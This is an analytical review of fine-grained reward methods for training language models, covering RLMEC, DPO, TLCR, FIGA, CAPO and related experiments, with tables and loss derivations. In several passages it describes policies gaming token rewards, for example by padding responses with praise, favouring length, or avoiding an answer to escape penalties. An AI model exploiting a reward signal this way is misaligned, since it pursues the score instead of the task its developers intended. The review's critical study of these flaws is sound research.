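In the Math-Shepherd experiments, PPO with a single score for the whole answer gained 4.2 points and beat rejection sampling. In the RLMEC experiments, vanilla PPO lost two points on the same test and finished below rejection sampling. The two set-ups differ in more than their PPO settings, since Math-Shepherd built its reward models on Mistral-7B, which is generally stronger than LLaMA 2 7B. Still, the Math-Shepherd result makes it hard to blame RLMEC's poor PPO scores on sequence-level rewards themselves.

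One possible cause is stale data, if the PPO runs, like RLMEC, used only rollouts from the starting model.

The comparison also omits GRPO, the outcome-only method that matters most now, because *DeepSeekMath* introduced it a month after RLMEC appeared. RLMEC's lead over PPO with a learned reward model is a poor predictor of how it would do against GRPO with a program that checks the answers.

### Why did DPO collapse in mathematics?

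DPO did well in question answering and was the best alternative at 13B, but in mathematics it lost 12.46 points at 7B and 10.93 at 13B. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to the training pairs. DPO treats one response as better and the other as worse, with nothing in between. They argue that response quality is hard to judge on difficult tasks such as mathematics, and that training on bad pairs produces a bad policy. They think RLMEC avoids this problem because its rewards are graded.

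This explanation is a bit odd, because mathematical answers are easier to check than most. A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, but that would also affect RLMEC if it sorts rollouts by their final answers. A simpler possible explanation is that DPO's loss can fall while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. Chen and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to test this.

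The cause of the earlier result is unclear, but it was not inherent to DPO. Five months later, members of the same group ran DPO on LLaMA 2 7B again, with different training data. *Not Everything is All You Need* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO raised the model's average on four mathematics tests, including GSM8K and MATH, from 51.1% to 52.0%.

The follow-up's question-answering results are more awkward for RLMEC. Both papers trained on ECQA and QASC, and they have three question-answering tests in common.

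| 7B model | ECQA, % | QASC, % | OpenBookQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, RLMEC experiments | 71.88 | 55.40 | 52.00 |
| RLMEC | 73.66 | 59.50 | 56.80 |
| Starting model, follow-up | 69.92 | 55.51 | 52.60 |
| DPO, follow-up | 75.07 | 60.37 | 57.00 |

Plain DPO in the follow-up scored higher than RLMEC on all three tests, although its starting point was slightly worse on average. The differences are small and come from separate experiments, so they don't establish that DPO is better. But DPO needed no rewriter: where a data set supplies only one answer, the follow-up uses it as the preferred response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. With well-chosen pairs and settings, DPO may match RLMEC in question answering with 7B models.

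### Training curves, first errors and selected examples

Chen and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence that RLMEC's training signal is better targeted.

Chen and colleagues plotted the 7B model's accuracy on the question-answering training set during training. Accuracy rose faster with RLMEC than with rejection sampling or DPO, and the RLMEC policy had nearly fitted the training set after about 120 steps, or roughly one example per question (15,732 questions at 128 examples per step). They attribute the faster rise to RLMEC's focus on mistakes. But the corrections also give RLMEC worked answers to questions that the policy got wrong, whereas plain rejection sampling trains only on what the policy got right. They could have separated the two explanations by also plotting rejection sampling with the rewriter's corrections. RLMEC's scores on unfamiliar tests ease the concern about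 overfitting that such a close fit to the training set would normally raise.

Chen and colleagues counted the steps between each solution's first mistake and its final answer. After training with RLMEC, fewer solutions had their first mistake more than seven steps before the answer, and more had it exactly seven steps before. Other methods produced no regular pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to correct its early mistakes. That is plausible, but the distance also depends on the solution's length. A mistake in step 3 of a 12-step solution is nine steps from the end. If the policy learns to write the same solution in 10 steps, the distance falls to seven, even though the mistake is still in step 3. Counting from the beginning of the solution would have avoided this.

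The last piece of evidence is a set of worked examples. One is the number series solution in which PPO with a critic scored the early, correct tokens below the later ones. RLMEC's rewriter, shown without clipping, scores it more sensibly, giving the reasoning good scores and the wrong final letter a bad one. The comparison is unfair, though, because the rewriter is given the reference solution, which contains the right letter, whereas a critic normally has to estimate the reward from the policy's text alone.

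In the example about the waiter's customers, the policies trained with rejection sampling and with PPO repeated the original mistake, 12 − 15 = 3. The RLMEC policy answered correctly by adding first (12 + 14 = 26, then 26 − 15 = 11), which avoids negative numbers. The rewriter would have marked 12 − 15 = 3 as the mistake, but because the policy avoided that subtraction, the example doesn't show whether it learned that the answer is −3.

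### What the experiments left out

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested RLMEC only on question answering and mathematics, although they expect it to be useful for matching human preferences and reducing hallucination (confident false statements). They lacked the computing budget to test models above 13B parameters, and they did not examine bias or other ethical risks. Other work, such as *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024), tested token rewards on human preferences.

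The models and tasks are now very old for this field. The best 13B policy scored 14.34% on MATH, and its solutions were short. The results don't show how well a rewriter would mark a 20,000-token solution, where better credit assignment should help most.

### Later tests of the same idea

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of RLMEC or a direct comparison that includes it. Later writers discuss it. For example, *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) includes its generative reward model in an overview of token-level methods. Two experiments that reuse parts of RLMEC's design come closest to a replication.

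ALLO, a follow-up method from the same group, trains a scorer much as RLMEC does, but with GPT-4 in place of Claude 2. The scorer flags the tokens in a bad response to which it assigns a low probability. A "forgetting" stage then makes those tokens less likely while updating only a small share of the model's parameters, and a "learning" stage applies a modified DPO. The complete method averaged 64.67% in question answering, compared with 62.99% for plain DPO, and 52.6% in mathematics, compared with 52.0%.

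The flagged tokens contributed little to this. The table has the four accuracy tests from ALLO's ablation.

| Training | QASC, % | OpenBookQA, % | MATH, % | MAWPS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.51 | 52.60 | 11.8 | 79.9 |
| Forgetting stage only | 56.16 | 53.20 | 11.8 | 79.9 |
| Learning stage only | 62.20 | 59.20 | 12.3 | 82.2 |
| Both stages | 62.31 | 59.60 | 13.0 | 82.5 |

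In ALLO, penalizing the flagged tokens alone barely changed the policy, whereas RLMEC without its imitation term lost 49 points on GSM8K. ALLO's loss probably explains part of the difference, because its gradient on a token shrinks as the token becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. ALLO also updates few parameters, which would limit the damage.

The geometry experiments of Ye and colleagues are a stronger test because they include GRPO. Their minimal-edit teacher gets no special training, and they use no imitation term. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on Geometry3K problems, so MathVerse measures how well the gains carry over to new problems.

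| Training | 2B, Geometry3K, % | 2B, MathVerse, % | 8B, Geometry3K, % | 8B, MathVerse, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 37.8 | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 42.1 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| Distillation on all tokens, larger teacher | 48.7 | 40.0 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| Minimal edits, larger teacher | 55.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 59.0 |
| Minimal edits, teacher of the same size | 49.8 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 53.0 |

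With a larger teacher, training with the minimal-edit scores outperformed GRPO in every column, by 3.5 to 10.7 points. With a frozen copy of the policy as the teacher, it outperformed GRPO in three of the four columns. GRPO scored well above its starting model in every column, which made it a reasonably strong baseline, unlike PPO in RLMEC.

However, GRPO used only whether each final answer was right, while the minimal-edit teacher also had a reference solution and a written description of the diagram. The distillation teacher in the table had the description but not the solution, and its results were much closer to those of the minimal-edit method, with the best score in one column. When the larger minimal-edit teacher did not have the reference solution, the 2B policy's score on Geometry3K fell from 55.4% to 47.1%. At least some of the advantage over GRPO therefore comes from the teacher's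 extra information.

The result also depends heavily on one setting, the weight of the corrective term relative to the GRPO reward. Ye and colleagues tried five weights with the 2B policy:

| Weight | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K, % | 44.2 | 43.2 | 55.4 | 40.7 | 36.6 |

Four of the five runs scored below GRPO's 44.7%. Ye and colleagues read the table as evidence that corrections work best when they complement the task reward without overwhelming it. But doubling the weight from 0.005 to 0.01 adds 12 points, and a smooth trade-off would rarely have so narrow a peak. Large differences between training runs could produce the same pattern, in which case choosing the best of five runs would exaggerate the method's lead. The other two 2B runs at a weight of 0.01, one with the same-size teacher and one without the reference solution, scored 49.8% and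 47.1%. They beat GRPO by 5.1 and 2.4 points, compared with 10.7 for the best run.

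## Token rewards for human preferences, learned from edited responses

RLMEC's rewriter uses a reference solution to locate mistakes, but most chatbot requests have no such solution. One explanation of machine learning, for example, can be better than another in many ways, and the usual training data contains only comparisons between whole responses. Minimal editing can still produce token labels for these requests. A strong language model improves the less preferred response with as few changes as possible, and the changed tokens become the labels. A discriminative model trained on these labels then scores the policy's tokens using only the prompt and the response, without further use of the generative model.

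### An average of token rewards inside the preference loss

Xu and colleagues take this approach in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. From each pair in an existing preference data set, they keep only the less preferred response. Claude 2 edits it to make it more helpful while leaving most of it unchanged, and the original and edited versions form a new pair. In one example, a response lists the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron. The edit correctly replaces iron with aluminum and rewrites a later sentence about iron. The method assumes that every edit is an improvement.

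The reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$, and the reward of a whole response is the average over its $T$ tokens. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the edited response $e$ and the original $o$:

$$L=-\log\sigma(R_e-R_o),\qquad R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Let $U$ be the set of unchanged tokens, and suppose that each has the same reward in both versions. The difference is then

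$$R_e-R_o=\Big(\frac{1}{T_e}-\frac{1}{T_o}\Big)\sum_{t\in U}r_t+\frac{1}{T_e}\sum_{\text{new}}r_t-\frac{1}{T_o}\sum_{\text{removed}}r_t.$$

If the two versions have the same length, the first bracket is zero and the unchanged tokens don't affect the loss. Training can then reduce the loss only by raising the rewards of new tokens and lowering those of removed ones. In a 10-token response with one substitution, a reward of 5 for "aluminum" and −5 for "iron" makes the edited version's average reward 1 point higher, which corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring it.

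Both conditions are doubtful. Unchanged tokens are certain to have equal rewards only up to the first edit. After that, their contexts differ, so the scorer can give them different rewards. If one token in the middle of a 100-token response is replaced and all other rewards stay equal, a 2-point difference in average reward requires a gap of 200 between the original token and its replacement. The difference could instead come from a gap of about 4 at each of the 51 tokens from the edit to the end, but that spreads the credit over harmless words. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating rewards works.

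Lengths often differ too. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 2 expanded an explanation of machine learning from 89 words to 138. If each word counts as one token, the first bracket is about −0.004, so training lowers the reward of every unchanged word. This downward push is more than half as strong as the upward push on each added word's reward.

Xu and colleagues replace PPO's usual KL penalties and single final score with the learned token rewards, $[r_1,\dots,r_n]$. They leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged, including generalised advantage estimation.

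However, the preference loss compares average token rewards, whereas PPO sums them. Adding a constant $c$ to every token reward leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine the rewards' zero point. In PPO, the same constant adds $cT$ to the total reward of a $T$-token response, so a positive $c$ favors longer responses and a negative $c$ favors shorter ones. A sequence-level reward doesn't have this problem because every response gets the constant once. The paper doesn't describe a correction.

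### Most of the gain came from the edited data

The experiments use the test bed for RLHF research from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). The policy is the 7B version of LLaMA, the predecessor of LLaMA 2. Claude compares the policy's responses with those of Davinci003, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

| Training | Win rate against Davinci003, % |
|---|---|
| PPO, original pairs, sequence-level reward | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
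| PPO, edited pairs, sequence-level reward | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| PPO, edited pairs, token-level rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

The edited data accounts for 4.7 points of the 5.1-point gain and the token rewards for 0.4. AlpacaFarm has 805 test instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and a difference of 0.4 is far too small to detect. It is therefore not evidence that token-level rewards are important, although Xu and colleagues interpret it that way.

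The 4.7 points are more convincing, but the form of the data may not explain them. Claude 2 wrote the edits and Claude judged the results, so the reward model may have learned Claude's preferences. The original labels may also have been noisier. Dubois and colleagues flip 25% of their simulated preferences at random to imitate inconsistent human annotators, and the edited pairs have no such noise. It is also unclear whether the same judge scored all three policies. The paper credits the results for the other models to Dubois and colleagues, who used 13 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models and reported a similar figure for PPO, 46.8%.

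Xu and colleagues also measured how often each reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on edited pairs did so 85.2% of the time, and the one trained on the original pairs 58.2%, each ±1.8. The paper doesn't specify whether both models scored the same pairs, and there are two reasons to doubt it:

- Human annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with one another on only 66% of ordinary comparisons, so 85.2% would be surprisingly high on such pairs. It is much more plausible on edited pairs, where a model can learn to recognise Claude 2's additions.
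- If the margins are standard errors, 1.8 points implies about 390 test pairs at 85.2% accuracy but about 750 at 58.2%.

If the test sets did differ, the two accuracies don't show which model would be better at ranking the policy's responses.

Training was faster, though. With token rewards on edited data, PPO reached its best performance in 2 hours, compared with 4 hours for standard RLHF, while training the reward model took 0.3 hours instead of 0.2. But this comparison changes both the data and the type of reward, so it's unclear which of them saved the time.

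### Labelling the tokens directly

*TLCR* avoids the undetermined-zero problem by training on token labels instead of averages. Its editor, GPT-4, receives both the response people chose and the one they rejected. It analyses why they preferred the first, then revises the second with minimal changes. The edits therefore contain some information about human judgement, whereas those of Xu and colleagues depend on Claude 2's judgement of helpfulness.

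A program aligns the rejected response with its revision by edit distance. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced are negative, tokens that it added or substituted are positive, and the rest are neutral. A scorer based on LLaMA 2 7B then learns to estimate $D$, the probability that a token is positive given the prompt and the preceding text. Its loss is

$$-p\log D-(1-p)\log(1-D),$$

where the label $p$ is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward is $2D-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

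The soft label of 0.5 gives zero a definite meaning. Suppose that in a certain context a token is positive in a share $p_+$ of the training examples, negative in a share $p_-$ and neutral in the remaining share $p_0$. The loss is smallest at $D=p_++\tfrac12 p_0$, so the ideal reward is

$$2D-1=2p_++p_0-(p_++p_-+p_0)=p_+-p_-.$$

A token that is positive in 10% of cases, negative in 30% and neutral in 60% gets a reward of −0.2. Text that the editor always leaves alone gets zero, so padding a response with it adds no reward. When the experimenters removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which gave it more positive rewards.

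The scorer's judgements in the paper's examples are mostly sensible. It penalises "Elon Musk" in a response that names him as chief executive of Mars, Inc., and when a response gives the same list of primes four times, it rewards the first list but not the repeats. But it also penalises "samoosa", presumably as a misspelling, although that is a standard spelling in South Africa.

On held-out examples, the scorer reproduced GPT-4's labels with 81.4% accuracy. No person labelled the tokens, so this figure measures agreement with GPT-4. *TLCR* presents it as evidence of alignment with human preferences, but GPT-4's edits may not reflect what people wanted changed.

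### Token rewards against standard RLHF

The *TLCR* experiments use a data set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 112,000 training examples. GPT-4 graded the trained policies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| PPO, sequence-level reward, edited pairs | 4.21 |
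| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, sequence-level reward, human pairs | 4.68 |
| ReMax, sequence-level reward | 4.76 |
| PPO, fixed token rewards | 4.89 |
| PPO, continuous token rewards (TLCR) | 5.04 |

ReMax is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value model. The fixed-reward version uses the same scorer but rounds its output to +1 or −1, or to 0 when the scorer is less than 60% confident.

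TLCR scores 0.36 points higher than standard PPO and 0.83 points higher than PPO on the same edited data. Continuous rewards add only 0.15 points over fixed rewards, which would be weak evidence on 80 conversations alone. But TLCR also won 60.8% of comparisons with the fixed version on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares two responses to each of 805 prompts. It won 77.2% against standard PPO and 66.7% against ReMax. Five human annotators chose among four policies' responses to 100 prompts and gave TLCR 45% of their votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

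This is better evidence for token rewards than the comparison by Xu and colleagues, but the edited data had opposite effects in the two experiments. With a sequence-level reward, edited pairs raised the win rate by 4.7 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.47 in *TLCR*. Similar preferences in the editor and the judge can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 was both editor and judge in *TLCR* and the edited pairs still did worse.

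Noise in the original labels is a possible explanation, since AlpacaFarm's random flips may have weakened the first baseline, and clean edited pairs could then look good by comparison. Edited pairs also have a disadvantage for training a sequence-level reward model. The two versions share most of their text, so the model learns little about ranking independently written responses, which it has to do during PPO. A token scorer only has to recognise good and bad wording as it appears. No published experiment tests this explanation directly.

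### Using the edits without reinforcement learning

FIGA, an earlier method from the group that developed RLMEC, uses the edits directly in a supervised loss, without training a reward model on them or using PPO. In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected prompts for which an existing reward model gave a low score to the response from Alpaca, a 7B model, and a high score to a reference response. ChatGPT then revised Alpaca's response towards the reference with few changes, at an estimated cost of $21 for 17,333 examples.

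The loss for one example is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{new}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+0.5\sum_{\text{removed}}\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the revision and $\hat y$ the original. The first sum makes the new tokens more likely and the second makes the removed ones less likely. Unchanged tokens have no weight.

FIGA raised Alpaca's average over seven measures from 31.7 to 34.9, compared with 33.1 for PPO trained on nearly five times as much data. More than a third of the gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Training on the unrevised references gave an average of only 31.1, so the revisions were better training targets than the references they imitated, even though the references scored higher.

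The penalties needed much more care than the rewards:

| Removed tokens that the loss penalises | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 |
| Only those to which the model gives more than about 55% | 34.9 |
| Only those to which it gives 55% or less | 29.3 |
| All | 28.1 |

Guo and colleagues explain that the second version, which FIGA uses, targets poor tokens that the model is confident about. The form of the loss probably also matters. The logarithm of a token's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so reducing the probability further always lowers the loss. PPO's clipping would limit these reductions.

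Guo and colleagues also tried to find important words directly, by asking ChatGPT to rate how much each word improved the response. With no penalties in any of the runs, these ratings led to averages of 31.4 and 31.6, compared with 34.2 for the edits. Comparing two texts seems to locate improvements better than asking a model to identify them.

Other papers have not reproduced FIGA's lead over PPO. FIGA scored below standard PPO in the *TLCR* experiments and below its own starting model in the RLMEC experiments.

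### Finer scores without edits

Preference data can also provide finer feedback without edits. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) distinguishes three sources of fine-grained labels: human annotation, rewrites by a stronger model, and labels for whole responses combined with a suitable training loss. Its method uses the third, adding terms to the loss that encourage the score at each prefix to match the expected final score. The same model can then serve as PPO's value model. Edit labels have no such connection to the final score, because they record only which tokens an editor changed.

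Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that tokens are too small a unit. A single token often has no clear meaning, so even people find it hard to label. Their reward model instead scores each sentence by the change it makes:

$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

If all sentences had equal weight, the intermediate terms would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-response reward. The model therefore learns a weight for each sentence, and the weighted sum goes into the Bradley-Terry loss.

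On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7%, against 78.0% for a response-level model and 76.4% for a token-level one. All three trained on the same ordinary preference pairs. The result shows that token rewards are hard to learn from whole-response labels, which is as much a reason to train on edited responses as to use sentence-level rewards.

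The trained policies are harder to rank. The table has the sentence-level policy's win rates on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Opponent's reward | Win rate, % | Win rate corrected for length, % |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token-level | 53.4 | 62.8 |

The token-level policy is the closer competitor until win rates are corrected for length. It then falls well behind, while the response-level policy is nearly level. This is probably because token rewards led to longer responses, which judges tend to favour. *TLCR* reports no win rates corrected for length, so longer responses could also explain some of its lead.

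*S2T-RLHF* (2026) limits the scope for padding by dividing a fixed amount of reward. A reward model scores each sentence, and a small network, trained together with the policy, splits that score among the sentence's tokens. The shares add up to 1, so the token rewards always sum to the sentence's score. The shares also can't be negative, which is a drawback because every token in a sentence then gets a reward of the same sign. A wrong word in a good sentence can at worst get a share close to zero.

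### What a small edit cannot fix

Edits work best as labels when the errors are confined to small parts of a response. Grammar correction is the clearest example, because the task is to fix errors while changing as little as possible. *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* gives edited tokens more weight in preference training and reports better results than strong baselines in English and Chinese.

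Even here, counting edits can mislead, since a sentence often has several good corrections. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) instead trains a reward model to score the corrected sentence as a whole, with separate scores for grammar, faithfulness and fluency. An auxiliary loss keeps some local supervision by training the model to predict whether the correction resolves each marked error.

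Tone is rarely confined to a few words. For example, a reply to a grieving person might be flippant in every sentence. If the editor softens only two phrases, the rest of the flippant text gets neutral labels, and the scorer learns that it is acceptable. If the editor replaces nearly every word, nearly every token gets a negative label, which is little better than one low score for the whole response.

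Edits that move text cause a different problem. Suppose a response gives three paragraphs of background before answering the question in its last sentence, and the edited version answers first. Edit distance has no operation for moving text, so the program records a deletion at the end and an insertion at the beginning, labeling the same words negative in one place and positive in the other. A scorer that reads the preceding text can learn from this that an answer belongs at the start. But it also learns to penalize an answer that comes after the background, so a policy that has already written the background gets a higher score if it never answers.

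Guo and colleagues did try to include structure. ChatGPT first classified each response's main fault as accuracy, detail, structure or something else, and each fault had its own editing prompt. The structure prompt requires both the organisation of the reference response and a low edit distance, which often conflict.

Their data gives a rough estimate of how much improvement small edits miss. On the reward model's scale, the original responses averaged −1.07, the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94. The revisions thus closed 57% of the gap between the originals and the references, with about half as many edits as it would take to turn the original into the reference. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from detail that the revisions left out, but some must come from qualities that depend on the whole response.

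Rewards for writing quality have a similar limit. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on preferences implied by edits to AI-generated text. The models reached 74% accuracy on a writing-quality benchmark, and nine professional writers took part in a validation study. The method made the text less idiosyncratic, but removing awkward phrases doesn't supply an interesting idea or a good plan, and according to the paper the result was still nowhere near expert writing.

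The edits also express the preferences of particular editors, who may disagree. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed even about whole responses, and there are usually many reasonable ways to improve a text. A neutral label may therefore mean only that this editor chose to change something else. Edits by the people who will use the text would be more direct evidence of what they want. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such an edit as a preference for the new version, a text to imitate and a cost. If the cost grows with the amount of editing, a user who rewrites an entire draft because its tone is wrong still gives a clear signal about the whole response, even though the problem does not lie in any individual token.

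## Judge models that write critiques and mark the wrong steps

An editor's changes reveal only indirectly which tokens were wrong, because a program has to infer them by comparing two texts. A judge model can name the faulty passages outright. The program then only has to find them in the response and give their tokens a number. Guo and colleagues had little success when they asked ChatGPT to rate every word of a response, but later experimenters asked coarser questions, such as which phrases are toxic or which steps of a solution are wrong. (Critiques have another use, as context for a model that scores tokens by their probabilities.)

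### Marking good and bad phrases

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, built an early version for three tasks: writing with a positive tone, avoiding toxic text and summarizing. Their critic is a frozen language model. It reads a description of the task, a few examples, the policy's text and sometimes the text's overall score, and picks out the phrases that helped or hurt. Each token in a good phrase gets an extra reward $r^{\text{in}}_t$ of +1 and each token in a bad one gets −1. The total reward is

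$$r_t=\alpha_1 r^{\text{ex}}_t+\alpha_2 r^{\text{in}}_t,$$

where $r^{\text{ex}}_t$ is the ordinary score for the whole text. For positive tone the weights are 1 and 0.2. If the policy writes "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", a good critic marks "dull" as negative and "superb" as positive, so these words earn −0.2 and +0.2.

With GPT-2 as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, 59% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 43% for PPO with only the overall score. The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper, so the set-ups may differ. A better comparison uses Llama 2 7B as both policy and critic. With plain PPO, 12.5% of prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, compared with 3.7% with the critic's marks.

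Cao and colleagues also ran a control in which they marked about the same share of tokens, chosen at random, and the benefit disappeared. The gain therefore depends on which tokens the critic marks and doesn't come merely from having more numbers in the reward.

These tasks are easy for a critic because a toxic word is toxic almost wherever it appears. PPO also adds up the marks, so a policy can get a higher reward by writing more praise. At a weight of 0.2, ten extra tokens of praise add as much reward as two points of overall score. Mathematical errors are harder to find, and whether a step is wrong depends on the problem.

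### From a list of wrong steps to token rewards

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary open model, either Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3-70B, to judge mathematical reasoning, with no extra training. A program splits the rollout into steps at line breaks and numbers them. The judge compares the rollout with a reference solution, states whether the rollout is correct and, if it isn't, lists the numbers of the wrong steps. The prompt ends with a request to answer directly, so the critique can be little more than a verdict and a list.

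Xie and colleagues instruct the judge to check each step on its own and not to fault a step just because it uses an earlier wrong result. In the baker's wrong solution, "12 - 5 = 8. 8 + 8 = 16.", a judge that follows this instruction marks only the first step as wrong. RLMEC's rewriter has no such instruction and may penalize the copied 8.

The reward for a token is

$$R_t=W_{\text{whole}}\,r_v-W_{\text{process}}\,\mathbb 1[t\text{ is in a wrong step}],$$

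where $r_v$ is 1 if a program finds the final answer right and 0 otherwise. With an outcome weight of 2 and a process weight of 1, there are four possible rewards:

| | Token in a correct step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Every token of a solution with the right answer thus scores higher than every token of one with the wrong answer. The +1 is probably uncommon, because the judge lists wrong steps only after calling the whole solution incorrect, which here means rejecting a solution whose final answer matches the reference. Rejecting such a solution can be worthwhile, since in one of the paper's examples a rollout about dice reaches the right answer, 20, by spurious reasoning.

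CAPO then normalizes the rewards much as GRPO does, but over tokens instead of rollouts:

$$\hat A_t=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the tokens of all the rollouts in the group. Suppose a group consists of the baker's wrong solution and the right one, "12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 15.", with each sentence as a step. Each solution has 12 tokens and each step has six. The mean reward is (12 × 2 − 6 × 1)/24 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is 1.30.

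| Tokens | Reward in CAPO | Advantage in CAPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, both steps | +2 | +0.96 | +1 |
| Wrong solution, first step (wrong) | −1 | −1.35 | −1 |
| Wrong solution, second step (correct in itself) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

Correct steps in a failed rollout still get a negative advantage, though a smaller one than in GRPO. The two solutions' advantages on their shared text, "12 - 5 =", cancel in GRPO but add up to about −0.4 in CAPO, because CAPO penalizes the entire wrong step, including the four tokens before the mistake. If the wrong solution had been "12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 16.", the shared first step would have gained about +0.4. So CAPO rewards good steps that precede an error, but it also discourages the opening of the step that contains the error.

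Unlike GRPO, CAPO can learn from groups in which every rollout fails. It scores the tokens in wrong steps below the rest, so the policy can learn which steps to avoid.

### Voting over several critiques

A judge makes mistakes, and with random sampling it makes different ones each time. In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues sample four critiques of each rollout and combine them by a vote. The choice of rule makes a large difference to which steps lose reward. Suppose that each critique marks 80% of wrong steps and 20% of correct ones, and that the critiques err independently:

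| Rule | Wrong steps marked | Correct steps marked |
|---|---|---|
| A single critique | 80% | 20% |
| All four agree | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least two of four | 97% | 18% |
| Any of the four | 99.8% | 59% |

Critiques from one model with one prompt won't make independent errors. If the model consistently misunderstands a method, all four critiques will be wrong together, and no rule for combining them will help.

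The rule hardly mattered for the policy based on Qwen2.5-7B. A single critique gave an average of 36.8%, and the voting rules gave between 36.3% and 37.0%. For a Llama policy with 1 billion parameters, unanimity was best at 18.8%, while the other rules gave between 16.4% and 17.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that weak models need the most reliable penalties, while stronger ones benefit from rules that miss fewer errors. That is possible, but most of the small model's gain over GRPO came from one four-option multiple-choice science test, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 34.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to answer in a usable form.

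More critiques seemed to help. Under the unanimity rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 33.2% on three general reasoning tests with two critiques, 34.1% with four and 35.0% with eight. Xie and colleagues attribute this to consensus averaging out noisy judgements, but under a unanimity rule each added critique can only remove marks. In the example above, eight critiques would unanimously mark only 17% of the wrong steps. The gain could therefore come partly from penalizing fewer steps. Testing majority voting with two, four and eight critiques would separate the two effects.

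This method takes considerable compute. With 16 rollouts per problem and four critiques of each, a model at least ten times the size of the policy has to judge 64 texts per problem, although it can list all the wrong steps of a rollout in one pass.

### How much CAPO improved on GRPO

The two larger policies in the experiments trained on about 9,800 competition-style problems. Qwen2.5-7B first learned from 860,000 written solutions, while Llama-3-3B was already an instruction-following model. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that the paper reports on four mathematics tests and three general ones.

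| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 24.3 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 28.6 |
| GRPO plus the judge's verdict on the whole answer | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| CAPO, one critique | 36.8 | 28.6 |
| CAPO, majority of four | 37.0 | 30.4 |

The printed averages don't all match the individual scores. For Qwen, the seven scores average 37.4% with majority voting and 35.4% with GRPO, so the gain is 2.0 points instead of 2.5. For Llama, they average 29.9% and 28.6%, a gain of 1.4.

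Much of the improvement comes from small tests. More than half of Qwen's gain comes from AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or by about two problems. All of Llama's gain comes from another contest, AMC 2023; without it, the average would have fallen slightly. Qwen's results on the two larger mathematics tests are better evidence. Majority voting gained 3.5 and 3.8 points there, and every other voting rule gained a similar amount. But all of these gains are measured against the same GRPO baseline, so if the baseline scored low by chance, they would all be inflated.

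The Qwen baseline looks weak, because GRPO did not improve on fine-tuning. Its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is very low and may have barely changed the policy, although Xie and colleagues report training to convergence. CAPO used the same rate, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

The row with the judge's verdict on the whole answer controls for the help of a much larger model. That verdict brought no gain, which suggests that marking individual steps matters. The control is incomplete, though, because a program already checks the answer, so the judge's verdict adds little.

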